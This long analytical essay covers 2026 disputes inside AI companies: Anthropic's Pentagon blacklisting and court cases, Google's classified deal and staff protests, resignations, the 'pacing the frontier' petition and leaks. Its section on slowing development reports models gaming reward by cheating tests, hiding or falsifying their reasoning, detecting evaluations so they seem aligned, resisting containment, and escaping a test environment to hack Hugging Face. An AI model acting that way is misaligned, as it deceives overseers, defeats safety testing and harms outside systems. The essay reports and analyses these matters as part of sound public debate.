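Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue that elected leaders should decide how to defend a country, within laws passed by its legislature. They object that a company able to forbid a lawful operation has a veto that voters didn't give it. People who worry about AI companies becoming too powerful have particular reason to take this argument seriously, because a veto over an army's best tools would give a company a great deal of power. Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government by dictating military policy.

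Soldiers also need to know that a system will work when they rely on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who argued much of the Pentagon's case, cited Anthropic's ability to alter Claude's guardrails and an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. But a commander who hears that a supplier has doubts about one operation may reasonably wonder whether the system will work during the next one.

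Michael also distrusted the company's staff. He said he would not want a defence contractor to design weapons with a model that might reflect the company's "constitution, their culture, their people" (Albergotti, 2026, *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*). A workforce that leans heavily one way politically can therefore become a commercial problem if a customer suspects that the product does too.

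Hassabis made a broader case for working with governments, saying that democratic values faced serious threats and could no longer be assumed to win out. On this view, an engineer who refuses to help a democracy's military does nothing to prevent military AI and makes it more likely that an authoritarian state will have the best of it. A careful company that refuses the work may also leave it to a less careful one. Even Turner concedes that xAI would have supplied the Pentagon whatever Google did.

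Many people in the industry seem comfortable with at least some of this work. Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page surveyed 160 American AI professionals for a 2020 report and found that most were positive or neutral about working with the Pentagon. The survey is small and several years old, but signature counts from protests are almost no guide to how many staff support a military contract, because supporters have little reason to start a petition when their company is about to sign it. Supporters who feel outnumbered in the company's internal channels may also keep quiet there.

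Critics of the Pentagon reply that a company can limit the use of its own product without dictating policy, because the government can buy from someone else. This argument is convincing when one company refuses, but less so if every supplier imposes the same limits, as the protesters at Google and OpenAI wanted.

A better reply is Turner's point that legislators did not write American surveillance laws with AI in mind, so a use can be lawful mainly because nobody considered it. A supporter of the Pentagon can answer that Congress should then change the law. The two sides might agree on that and still disagree about what companies should do in the meantime.

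### The letter and OpenAI's deal

As Anthropic's deadline approached, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It asked their leaders to stand together and refuse the same two uses. The letter argued that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in.

A simple model shows how hard this sort of agreement is to sustain. Suppose a company would be 1 unit better off if every supplier refused the Pentagon's terms than if it accepted them, but 4 units worse off if it refused and any other supplier accepted. Let *p* be the probability that all the others refuse. Refusing makes sense only if

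*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 4,

which means *p* must be above 0.8. With two rivals, each independently 90% likely to refuse, *p* is 0.81 and the company should refuse. With three, *p* falls to 0.73 and it should accept. The numbers are invented, but a letter signed by staff at several companies could help by making each company more confident about the others. It can't help if one supplier is certain to accept.

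OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. It said the contract protected the same two limits Anthropic had insisted on, although some analysts found wide loopholes in the wording. Within days OpenAI added stronger language against domestic surveillance, and Sam Altman admitted the company had rushed the announcement.

The letter therefore failed to produce a joint refusal. It may have contributed to the new wording, but OpenAI was also facing complaints from the press and the public, and there is no good way to separate the letter's effect from theirs.

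Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in early March. She said AI had an important role in national security, but that surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they had received. Her complaint was partly about how OpenAI had made the decision. The company kept the contract.

### The court brief

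Anthropic challenged its designation in two federal courts on 9 March. More than 30 employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a brief supporting the company. They argued as technical experts that Anthropic's concerns were legitimate. The best-known signatory was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

Google did not file a brief of its own, though Microsoft did. Turner had sent Google's lawyers several memos arguing that the company should file one. If the government could punish Anthropic for refusing a contract term, Turner wrote, it could threaten Google with the same punishment in every future negotiation.

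The brief seems to have affected a separate negotiation between Google and the Pentagon. A former official told the *New York Times* that the Google signatures had added to the Pentagon's worries about relying on the company, according to an extract in Turner's essay. Officials remembered that Google had dropped Maven after a staff protest eight years earlier and feared that it could back out again. Google still signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon seven weeks after the brief.

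There is little sign that the brief decided Anthropic's case. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company, and on 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to block a separate designation under another law. Together, the rulings left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies.

The final rulings split in the same way. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that on 27 August the California court set aside the designation before it, after finding that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation". A week later a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist anyway. Curi (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not entirely agree about the company.

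On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a supplier can present a risk by controlling how its product works, even "with noble intentions". Anthropic had said that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges answered that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use the same version forever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for advocating AI regulation.

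Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to deal with sabotage and deception, and that Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. For now, the designation and Anthropic's two limits both remain in place.

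### Did researchers prevent a settlement?

Anthropic's refusal was its leaders' decision, and there is no sign that staff had to force it on them. Curi does report that researchers later "complicated" the company's efforts to strike a deal with the Pentagon, but she does not explain how.

Executives may have been prepared to accept terms that their researchers would not, which would be a good example of scarce employees using their bargaining power. The researchers might also have complicated the talks by criticising the administration in public, even if they and the executives wanted the same terms. Amodei himself had made an agreement harder in March, when his memo criticising Trump leaked. Without knowing what the company offered and who objected, we can't say whether the researchers prevented a settlement or only complicated the talks.

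It is reasonably clear that the Pentagon had to consider Anthropic's staff as well as its executives, because an agreement that drove away important researchers would have been worth less to both sides.

### Immigration enforcement

In January 2026, federal officers shot and killed Renée Good and Alex Pretti during immigration operations in Minneapolis. Hundreds of tech workers signed an open letter asking their chief executives to call the White House and demand that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) leave American cities. The workers also wanted companies to cancel their contracts with the agency and speak out against its conduct.

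Some leaders did speak out. Altman told OpenAI's staff in an internal message that ICE was going too far, and Amodei publicly condemned what was happening in Minnesota. Turner recalls in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Dean, at Google, called the killing of Pretti "absolutely shameful". These statements probably reassured many employees, but criticising an agency is a much smaller step than refusing to sell to it.

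ICE used Google's cloud services through intermediaries, and an official inventory listed Google among the providers of generative AI to ICE's parent department. Turner asked Dean how to get Google to stop selling to ICE. Dean suggested writing to the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three in February, but none of them replied.

In the email, Turner asked Google to stop working with ICE and the rest of the Department of Homeland Security, including through intermediaries. Turner wrote that the problem was the detention of citizens and the abuse of detainees, not working with lawful administrations of either party. Google said publicly that immigration agents were merely using commercially available cloud services. According to Turner, a large staff petition had already failed to persuade the company. The email led to no known change either.

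Party politics entered the dispute despite Turner's careful wording. ICE is a lawful agency, and voters had elected a president who promised mass deportations. A reader's reply to *Why I left Google DeepMind* pointed out that a Republican at Google might think helping ICE prevents crime. Military work divides people in both parties, but opinions about immigration enforcement follow party lines closely. If Google's workforce leans as Democratic as the employees who make political donations, an employee who supports ICE has much more reason to keep quiet about it than one who opposes it.

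### Turner's proposal

After the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, Turner focused on keeping Google from accepting the same terms. On 26 February he asked colleagues on an internal channel to "stand strong with Anthropic". More than 125 people responded with a heart, and could see from the other hearts that they were not alone. Turner contacted them privately, and within a day or two about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two lines.

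Turner thought most signatures were worth little on their own. He estimated that Google could replace a hundred research engineers but would struggle if it lost a few famous scientists. In the model of voice and exit, *L* is large for Dean and small for almost everyone else. Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March, hoping Dean would threaten to quit.

He had also prepared a 25-page proposal setting out two rules for Dean to demand. Google's AI could not select and attack human targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, and it could not turn bulk data into intelligence on individuals who were not already under investigation. Missile defence, logistics and research would still be allowed. If the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos showing why the Pentagon's intended uses were lawful.

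Under the proposal, a review body of seven senior staff, with two seats reserved for Google Cloud, would advise on contracts. It could delay a deal by at most ten days. Executives could overrule it, but all AI employees would learn from a yearly report that they had done so. The proposal was therefore fairly modest and, much like the petition, relied on making a bad decision embarrassing.

Dean did not take up the idea of leading the review body. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to their own staff, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Turner went back to the two senior staff, and they stopped replying.

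### Google's agreement

IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April, hours after more than 600 employees publicly asked Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse. The agreement allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It says the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

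Turner considers the phrase "should not" unenforceable and the terms weaker than OpenAI's. Managers had assured staff that the Pentagon would only get access through an API, the interface that ordinary business customers use. Requests made this way normally pass through Google's computers, where the company can check them. Turner guessed that the military would instead run Gemini on its own isolated servers. This fits Google's 2025 announcement, noted by EconoTimes, that the government had authorised Gemini to run on hardware cut off from outside networks for secret and top-secret work. If the Pentagon does run Gemini this way, Google can do little to check whether it respects the limits.

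The protest looks smaller than the one over Maven. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from about 3.5% to 0.3%. This may be partly because the later letter's organisers had much less time. Many of its signatories seem to have come from the AI teams, where 600 people would be a far larger share. Even so, Pichai could probably have worked out that this protest was less likely to spread across the company.

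Staff won no binding limits. Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, reasoning that the contract would have contained such limits if he had. Their absence is weak evidence, because the Pentagon had just blacklisted Anthropic rather than accept binding limits, and it might have refused Google too. As Turner recognises, Google's real alternative was to walk away from the deal. It is not known whether Dean could have persuaded Pichai to do that.

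Google did withdraw from other military work, leaving a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms on 11 February. It cited a lack of resources, but the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review, according to records that Bloomberg News saw. Turner's posts can't have caused this, because he wrote the first of them two weeks later. The review process may be a lasting result of the Maven protest, since Google introduced its AI principles in response to that protest. A drone swarm is also a more obvious case for reviewers than a general licence to use Gemini, because it is easy to recognise as military technology.

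### Resignations and a union vote

Turner left on 9 June without another job. A Google director also resigned that month over the military contracts, saying management had lost its "moral compass" (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*). Andreas Kirsch, an AI researcher who had called himself "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement in April, resigned in October.

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left the same month after three years at the company. She had been on leave since Google signed the Pentagon contract. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her objection to present military contracts with speculative fears about an AI apocalypse. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared retaliation, according to 王 (2026) in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*. Google replied that employees have safe ways to raise concerns and that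 its policies forbid retaliation.

The BBC reported that others had left or were preparing to, but did not say how many. The departures known by name are far below the 31% of researchers who told Zhang and colleagues they would resign or threaten to. The comparison is a little unfair, because the survey asked about an employer that had decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, while Google had agreed only to sell a model that the military might use in them. None of the resignations is known to have changed the contract.

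Dean left Google in August to found a start-up with three colleagues. Pichai held several meetings to try to keep them, which suggests Turner was right about Dean's bargaining power. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with a pledge Dean had signed in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that no public evidence connected it to the Pentagon. Dean said the team wanted the fun and freedom of a start-up.

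In May, Google DeepMind staff in Britain voted to unionise over the military contracts, according to Nolan (2026) in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. A union could protect members who can't bargain alone, but it would not automatically have a say in who Google's customers are. British law can force an employer to negotiate with a union it refuses to recognise, but only over pay, hours and holidays.

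A strike might put more pressure on Google. To be lawful, it would have to be mainly about matters such as working conditions or staff duties, rather than the company's politics. DeepMind's staff could argue that they never agreed to build military technology. Google could answer that their duties haven't changed, since an engineer who improves Gemini does the same work whether or not the Pentagon is a customer.

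## Public disagreement over how fast to build AI

The speed of AI development is a vaguer target for protest than Google's Pentagon contract, which the company could either sign or refuse. The pace of development results from thousands of decisions about computing power, hiring and how long to test models. Employees who think the industry is moving too fast have mostly argued about its general direction, and in 2026 many did so publicly under their own names.

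### Stop, slow down or keep going

Some insiders at OpenAI and Anthropic have said anonymously that the companies should stop training new models entirely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). Researchers who have spoken under their own names have generally asked for less than a complete stop.

One reason to stop is that safety tests are becoming less informative. Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and a capable model can sometimes score higher by cheating. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote out before answering, but Mills's sources said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that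 they would "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not", as Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, reports. (An aligned model is one that does what people intend.)

Suppose a safe model passes a test 95% of the time, and an unsafe model passes 10% of the time when it doesn't detect the test. A pass is then good evidence of safety, because a safe model is 9.5 times as likely to pass. If the unsafe model detects the test and passes 90% of the time, the ratio falls to 1.06 and a pass is almost no evidence of safety. Anyone who thinks unsafe models now detect tests has a good reason not to train anything stronger, although Selsam's warning is also compatible with only slowing down.

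Many more named people support slowing down by agreement. In a comment on the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that nobody would stop alone, so "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, wanted the labs to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Executives have taken this position too. Dario Amodei published an essay in favour of industry-wide pacing. When OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits, Sam Altman called the proposal "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile".

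A third group would keep building because they want a careful company to be in the lead. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks AI could kill everyone but also believes that his employer "is trying its best", and he has stayed. The reasoning is easier to assess with some symbols. Let *r* be the chance of disaster if a careless company leads, and *s* the lower chance if the careful one does. Let *q* be the probability that the careful company gets ahead by staying in the race, and *d* the extra danger it creates by making everyone else hurry. Staying in is safer than dropping out if

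*q*(*r* − *s*) > *d*.

With *q* at 40%, *r* at 20% and *s* at 12%, the benefit is 3.2 percentage points. If the company's presence adds more danger than that, the company should drop out. Nobody knows the real numbers, so two people can both find the technology terrifying and still disagree about whether to work on it.

Others would continue because they distrust the alarm. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued in July that doom-mongering and centralised regulation were the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026). Few current researchers seem to argue publicly that the danger is overstated. Perhaps few believe it, but those who do may feel outnumbered or see no need to campaign for development that is already under way.

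A person can hold more than one of these positions. Amodei wants the industry to slow down together and keeps building in the meantime.

### The "pacing the frontier" petition

The petition went online on 28 July 2026, the week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. It launched with 1,134 signatures (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later passed 1,200 (Le Monde Informatique, *Plus de 1200 salariés de l'IA appellent à ralentir la course*).

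The signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development.

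The 2026 signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so their petition united people like Gao, who wanted to slow the race, with people who only wanted the option to do so later. Huxiu notes that the backers of a 2023 open letter demanding a pause came from outside the leading companies. The 2026 signatories were much better placed, probably in part because their demand was much milder.

The petition's website gives no totals by company. Of the 20 signatories it lists first, eight work at Anthropic, four at Google or Google DeepMind, three each at Meta and OpenAI, and one each at the OpenAI Foundation and Thinking Machines. The organisers presumably chose those names for their prominence, so they are weak evidence about where the other thousand or so signatories work.

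Korbak and colleagues' count of 394 OpenAI signatories is more useful. If the total was about 1,200, about 800 signatories worked elsewhere. Even if all 800 had worked at Anthropic, they would have been 16% of its roughly 5,000 employees, and the true share must be lower because staff at Google and Meta also signed. Most employees at every frontier company did not sign, though nobody knows how many of them the organisers reached.

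A signature from a Meta employee would also be better evidence of conviction than one from an Anthropic employee. Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders signed the petition and the company endorsed it, so an Anthropic engineer risked very little by signing and might even have felt expected to. OpenAI supported the petition too. At Meta, Zuckerberg published his objection on the same day, although his chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond, according to ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

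Leaders and some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic signed the same petition, and it was addressed to a government, so it is poor evidence of a split between staff and executives at either company. The visible split at Meta was between the founder and some of his most senior scientists.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Six weeks later, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives".

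Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, but he did not accuse either company of faking it, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he has left the industry.

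Coxon told an interviewer the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with its competitors, according to Mills's *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). But he predicted that competition would lead to such compromises: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". In the terms used above, competition would shrink the gap between *r* and *s* until the careful company was hardly safer than the others. He also described what sometimes felt like excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which would make *r* look larger than it is. Both points weaken the case for staying in the race, even if nobody at Anthropic has behaved badly so far.

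*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts had more than 100 million views overnight and 169 million by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI. Some news reports counted each view as a different person, but one person can account for several views, so the audience was probably smaller.

Current Anthropic employees then backed him. "Jacob is correct here", Hubinger replied, adding that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* that Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on supervising models that may outperform their overseers, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

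If Marks is right, Anthropic, at least, is not divided between worried staff and complacent bosses. Coxon had similarly written that executives and senior researchers chose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but expressed fear in private.

Neither company immediately answered the Associated Press, whose report Fortune published as *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Amodei soon responded that he mostly agreed with Coxon, but the plan he set out had Anthropic continuing to build. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, all within nine hours of one another.

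This happened four days after Coxon resigned, and he may well have affected the timing, but the executives were already moving in that direction. Altman had suggested in a July interview that companies might have to pace AI development, Amodei had signed the petition that month, and OpenAI's leaders had issued new warnings only days before the resignation.

After Anthropic's stock market debut in November, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. That sounds stronger than the company's filing, which Mowshowitz read as ruling out most slowing unless competitors slowed too. Wright notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic needs the government's permission to slow down, but that both have continued training more powerful models.

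### Doubts about Coxon's motives

Some critics of the warnings thought that AI companies were exaggerating the power of their products to raise their valuations and to attract regulation that would protect them from smaller rivals. Coxon anticipated this by writing that his fears were "not a marketing stunt". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his shares there would have vested, so he gained nothing from a rise in Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but publicly calling the company irresponsible would be unlikely to raise their value.

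The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made almost the opposite accusation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" (AGI is artificial general intelligence) who had belonged to an organised ideological group before joining either company, and he claimed that Coxon's network helped him time and publicise the resignation. Goertzel still thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) also suggested that there was more to the resignation than the first reports had conveyed.

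Goertzel's criticism matters even if it doesn't refute Coxon's argument. The public heard a story about an insider who saw something alarming and quit. If Coxon was already alarmed when he was hired, his fear is weaker evidence about what insiders see. The same selection problem arose with voter records, and it applies to Hubinger and Marks too, since people often go into alignment research because they already worry about AI. It would be more informative if a colleague who used to dismiss the danger changed their mind.

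Organised publicity is not evidence of bad faith. Unions and companies also plan their announcements, and someone who sincerely thinks everyone may die has good reason to choose the timing carefully.

### How Washington reacted

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, said the day after the resignation that he agreed with Coxon. He promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and introduced a ban later that month. It has not become law.

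The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that the Republican senators Ted Cruz and John Thune joined the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in sponsoring a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block models that pose a catastrophic risk. Cruz had earlier tried to stop states from regulating AI, but lost by 99 votes to 1. The article credits Coxon's resignation, and particularly Hubinger's quick confirmation, with uniting the three senators.

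This needs confirmation from other reporting. If the bill exists as described, the senators were probably already working on it and the resignation gave them a reason to announce it, because the article appeared only four days after Coxon's posts, which is very little time to draft a law and agree on it.

Donald Trump called the demands for a slowdown a "HOAX" that would weaken the United States against China. If Cruz and Thune did sponsor the bill, the most visible disagreement was among Republicans. The reactions of a few politicians don't show how each party's voters felt, but they don't fit a simple split between Democrats who fear AI and Republicans who want more of it. Party and views on AI policy seem to be about as loosely connected in Congress as they are inside the companies.

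### Anonymous reports of a rift

That autumn, news reports increasingly described unhappiness with executives. In September, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reported that researchers had told NPR the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. On 24 November, Mills published the most detailed account, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic.

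According to these sources, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Recent breakthroughs in mathematics and other fields had shocked researchers, and in internal tests the models had become difficult or impossible to contain. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared these leaders would put profits first.

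OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This last point is a serious objection to the compromise some insiders favoured, because a model that escapes from a test environment can cause damage without being released publicly, as the attack on Hugging Face demonstrated.

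Two dozen sources are good evidence that a debate is taking place. If several people with direct knowledge describe it independently, a reporter has much less reason to worry that one of them made it up. Sources can also explain the arguments and reveal disagreements that a company's official statements hide.

Interviews with employees can't show how common a view is, and "many employees" could mean 50 people or 5,000. Suppose that 5% of the roughly 9,500 people at the two companies want to stop training. If one in ten of them would talk to a reporter, but only one in 200 of the others would, the reporter could find about 48 people who want to stop and 45 who don't. A view held by one employee in 20 would then seem to be held by about half. Even a random sample of two dozen employees would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, and Mills's sources included people outside the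 companies.

Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't check whether they are mostly safety researchers. But anonymity also lets people describe doubts they would not risk publishing under their own names, so named statements have their own bias. VandeHei and Allen offer slightly better evidence of a trend, because they had been talking to dozens of insiders for months and found them increasingly frightened. If these were mostly the same people throughout, a change in who was willing to talk can't explain the change in mood.

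Retelling a report can also make a division seem much deeper than the original described. Mills wrote that some insiders thought the problem of controlling advanced models was fixable. Wright summarized this as a belief that humanity would always be able to outsmart and control AI, however powerful it became. Mills described people who expect researchers to find a solution, but a reader of Wright's summary would think they saw hardly any problem.

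### Speaking out or working from within

Employees who want change have to decide whom to persuade. A researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing must convince a few senior colleagues, and a podcast is unlikely to change their minds. A frank message in a company-wide Slack channel will reach more of the people who build the model. Public criticism can also lead executives to see safety researchers as troublemakers and consult them less, including those who never spoke publicly.

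Large companies often control interviews as well. A researcher who uses one to call for the whole industry to stop may keep their job but be refused permission for the next interview. This is fairly ordinary for a press office, and it needn't mean the company is ignoring safety. Many researchers could reasonably decide that a few podcasts are not worth a dispute with their employer.

Because of this compromise, the public hears mostly from people who are being careful. A legislator who listens to a cheerful interview about alignment research may conclude that the experts have the problem under control. The legislator may also think that if these people really believed AI might kill everyone, they would say so more plainly and ask someone to stop them. When staff share their strongest opinions only inside the company, outsiders have a reason to disbelieve the company's warnings.

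Silence also affects colleagues, because under the threshold model of dissent, one respected researcher who speaks openly can lead several others to do the same. An employee who disagrees only in private may persuade a few managers but leave everyone else with the impression that nobody shares that view.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon in public and kept working at Anthropic, which suggests that the choice is less strict than either side assumes. His reply was probably more persuasive than the resignation in one respect, because a serving head of alignment science is hard to dismiss as a disgruntled former employee. He also had much more internal influence to lose than Coxon, who had little after four months at the company.

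Public dissent may also reduce a company's influence with the government. Curi found that officials in Washington were frustrated by AI companies that opposed a proposal one month and supported it the next. One source close to the administration said that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy, although a White House official praised the company as a partner. Whether this is bad depends on one's view of the policies OpenAI would otherwise have pursued.

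The public record overstates the effect of speaking out relative to private persuasion, which leaves few traces even when it succeeds. Anyone can see how many views Coxon's posts received, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's new safety requirements or Anthropic's delay in training started with an employee's internal memo.

Whether employees do better to speak publicly or ask privately probably depends on who can grant the request. Only governments can bind every company, so an employee who wants a slowdown by agreement eventually has to persuade people outside the company. A manager can grant a request for a more reliable safety test, and an employee may get it sooner by asking quietly.

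### Open culture or bargaining power

Most companies would be unhappy if a department head said publicly that their product might kill everyone. Anthropic's apparent tolerance of Hubinger and Marks could reflect a culture that values open argument, as many AI companies began as research labs with that habit. But Curi counts the freedom to post online among the perks of elite researchers, and a company might tolerate public criticism to keep them, just as it pays some of them millions of dollars to stay.

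The two explanations differ on how the company would treat critics it could easily replace. If its culture is open, a recruiter should be able to criticise the pace of development as freely as Hubinger, but if it tolerates critics because of their bargaining power, the recruiter should receive a warning. The current employees known to have endorsed Coxon's concerns by name lead research teams, so their treatment can't show which explanation is right.

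Hubinger and Marks expressed a fear that their chief executive largely shares and that fits the company's stated mission. An engineer who wrote that Anthropic's warnings were nonsense and its safety work a waste of money would be a harder test of its openness to dissent. So would someone who criticised a particular product shortly before its launch, since a general warning about superintelligence is unlikely to drive away customers. Anthropic had a record-breaking stock market debut ten weeks after Coxon's posts.

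OpenAI's employees also criticised their president's politics without any known punishment, but in October the company dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. A company could consistently allow employees to post opinions while punishing them for disclosing information, but employees who are unsure exactly where the boundary lies may become more cautious about both.

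The explanation is probably a mixture, with the scarcity of researchers protecting habits that might otherwise have faded as the companies grew. That protection may not last if AI companies automate AI research, which the petition's signatories warned they could be close to doing. The companies would then need their researchers less and could more easily ignore or replace those who object to the pace of development.

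## Leaks of internal messages

Much of what the public knows about arguments inside AI companies comes from leaked messages. A Slack thread given to a reporter reveals what colleagues wrote in confidence, while an employee's online post reveals only that employee's opinion.

### Why people leak

Suppose an employee finds an internal message showing that a model failed a safety test a week before its release. Sending the message to a reporter could warn the public. If the company has announced that the model passed, the leak would also correct a false statement. Leaks like these are the easiest to defend, but the defense depends on whether the danger is real, whether the employee could have raised it internally, and what else the message reveals.

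Other leakers want to win an argument at work. Someone who is losing a dispute over a contract can, by leaking messages, bring in customers, politicians and the press, who may have more influence over executives than colleagues do. The Slack messages about Greg Brockman's donations may have been leaked for this reason, though the leaker hasn't explained why. The tactic is hard on colleagues who took the other side, because they thought only coworkers would read what they wrote.

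A leaker may want to harm a rival faction, perhaps by passing on the one sentence that makes a rival look foolish. Some people enjoy a reporter's attention. Leaks with these motives are harder to excuse, but they can still contain something the public ought to know.

A leaker who wanted to warn the public would have been satisfied if the company had published the same information itself, but one who wanted to humiliate a colleague would not. Outsiders can rarely use this to tell the motives apart, because they don't know who the leaker is, and any source has reason to give a reporter the most flattering explanation. When James Damore's memo reached the press in August 2017, the leak suited both critics who wanted Google to act against him and supporters who wanted more people to read him. It usually makes more sense to judge a leaked document by its accuracy and importance than by the leaker's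 character.

### How political division could cause leaks

Political division most directly encourages leaks meant to win a dispute or hurt a rival, since both require an opponent. It has less effect on leaks meant as warnings, because a problem such as a failed safety test is equally dangerous whether or not staff agree politically. However, employees who distrust their managers are less likely to expect an internal complaint to work, so they may leak a warning instead.

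Political division can also weaken employees' loyalty, giving them less reason to keep the company's secrets. Recruits who come mainly for the money, as Dario Amodei reportedly fears some of Anthropic's do, may also feel less loyal. But they have more to lose if the company catches them leaking, so they could leak either more or less than their colleagues.

Finally, employees with a political complaint can easily find reporters and legislators who agree with them, whether they think the company is too friendly to Donald Trump or too left-wing. Someone in a small political minority at work may have far more allies outside the company than inside it, which makes talking to a reporter more attractive than posting on Slack.

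Leaks probably also depend on whether staff are divided from their executives or from each other. If staff mostly agree with each other and disagree with their executives, a leaker who embarrasses the executives can expect quiet approval from colleagues. If the staff themselves are polarised, many colleagues might see the same leak as a betrayal, and some might retaliate with leaks of their own.

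There is little evidence about how strong these effects are. Heath (2026), in *Dario's big leak*, wrote that Amodei's frequent long messages to staff "almost never leak" and could find only two that had. This fits the idea that political division causes leaks, because politically engaged employees at Anthropic mostly agree with their leaders. But Anthropic also selected its staff unusually carefully. Even applicants for back-office jobs had a "culture interview", according to a *Washington Post* article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026). Trustworthy recruits could explain the rarity of leaks just as well as political agreement could.

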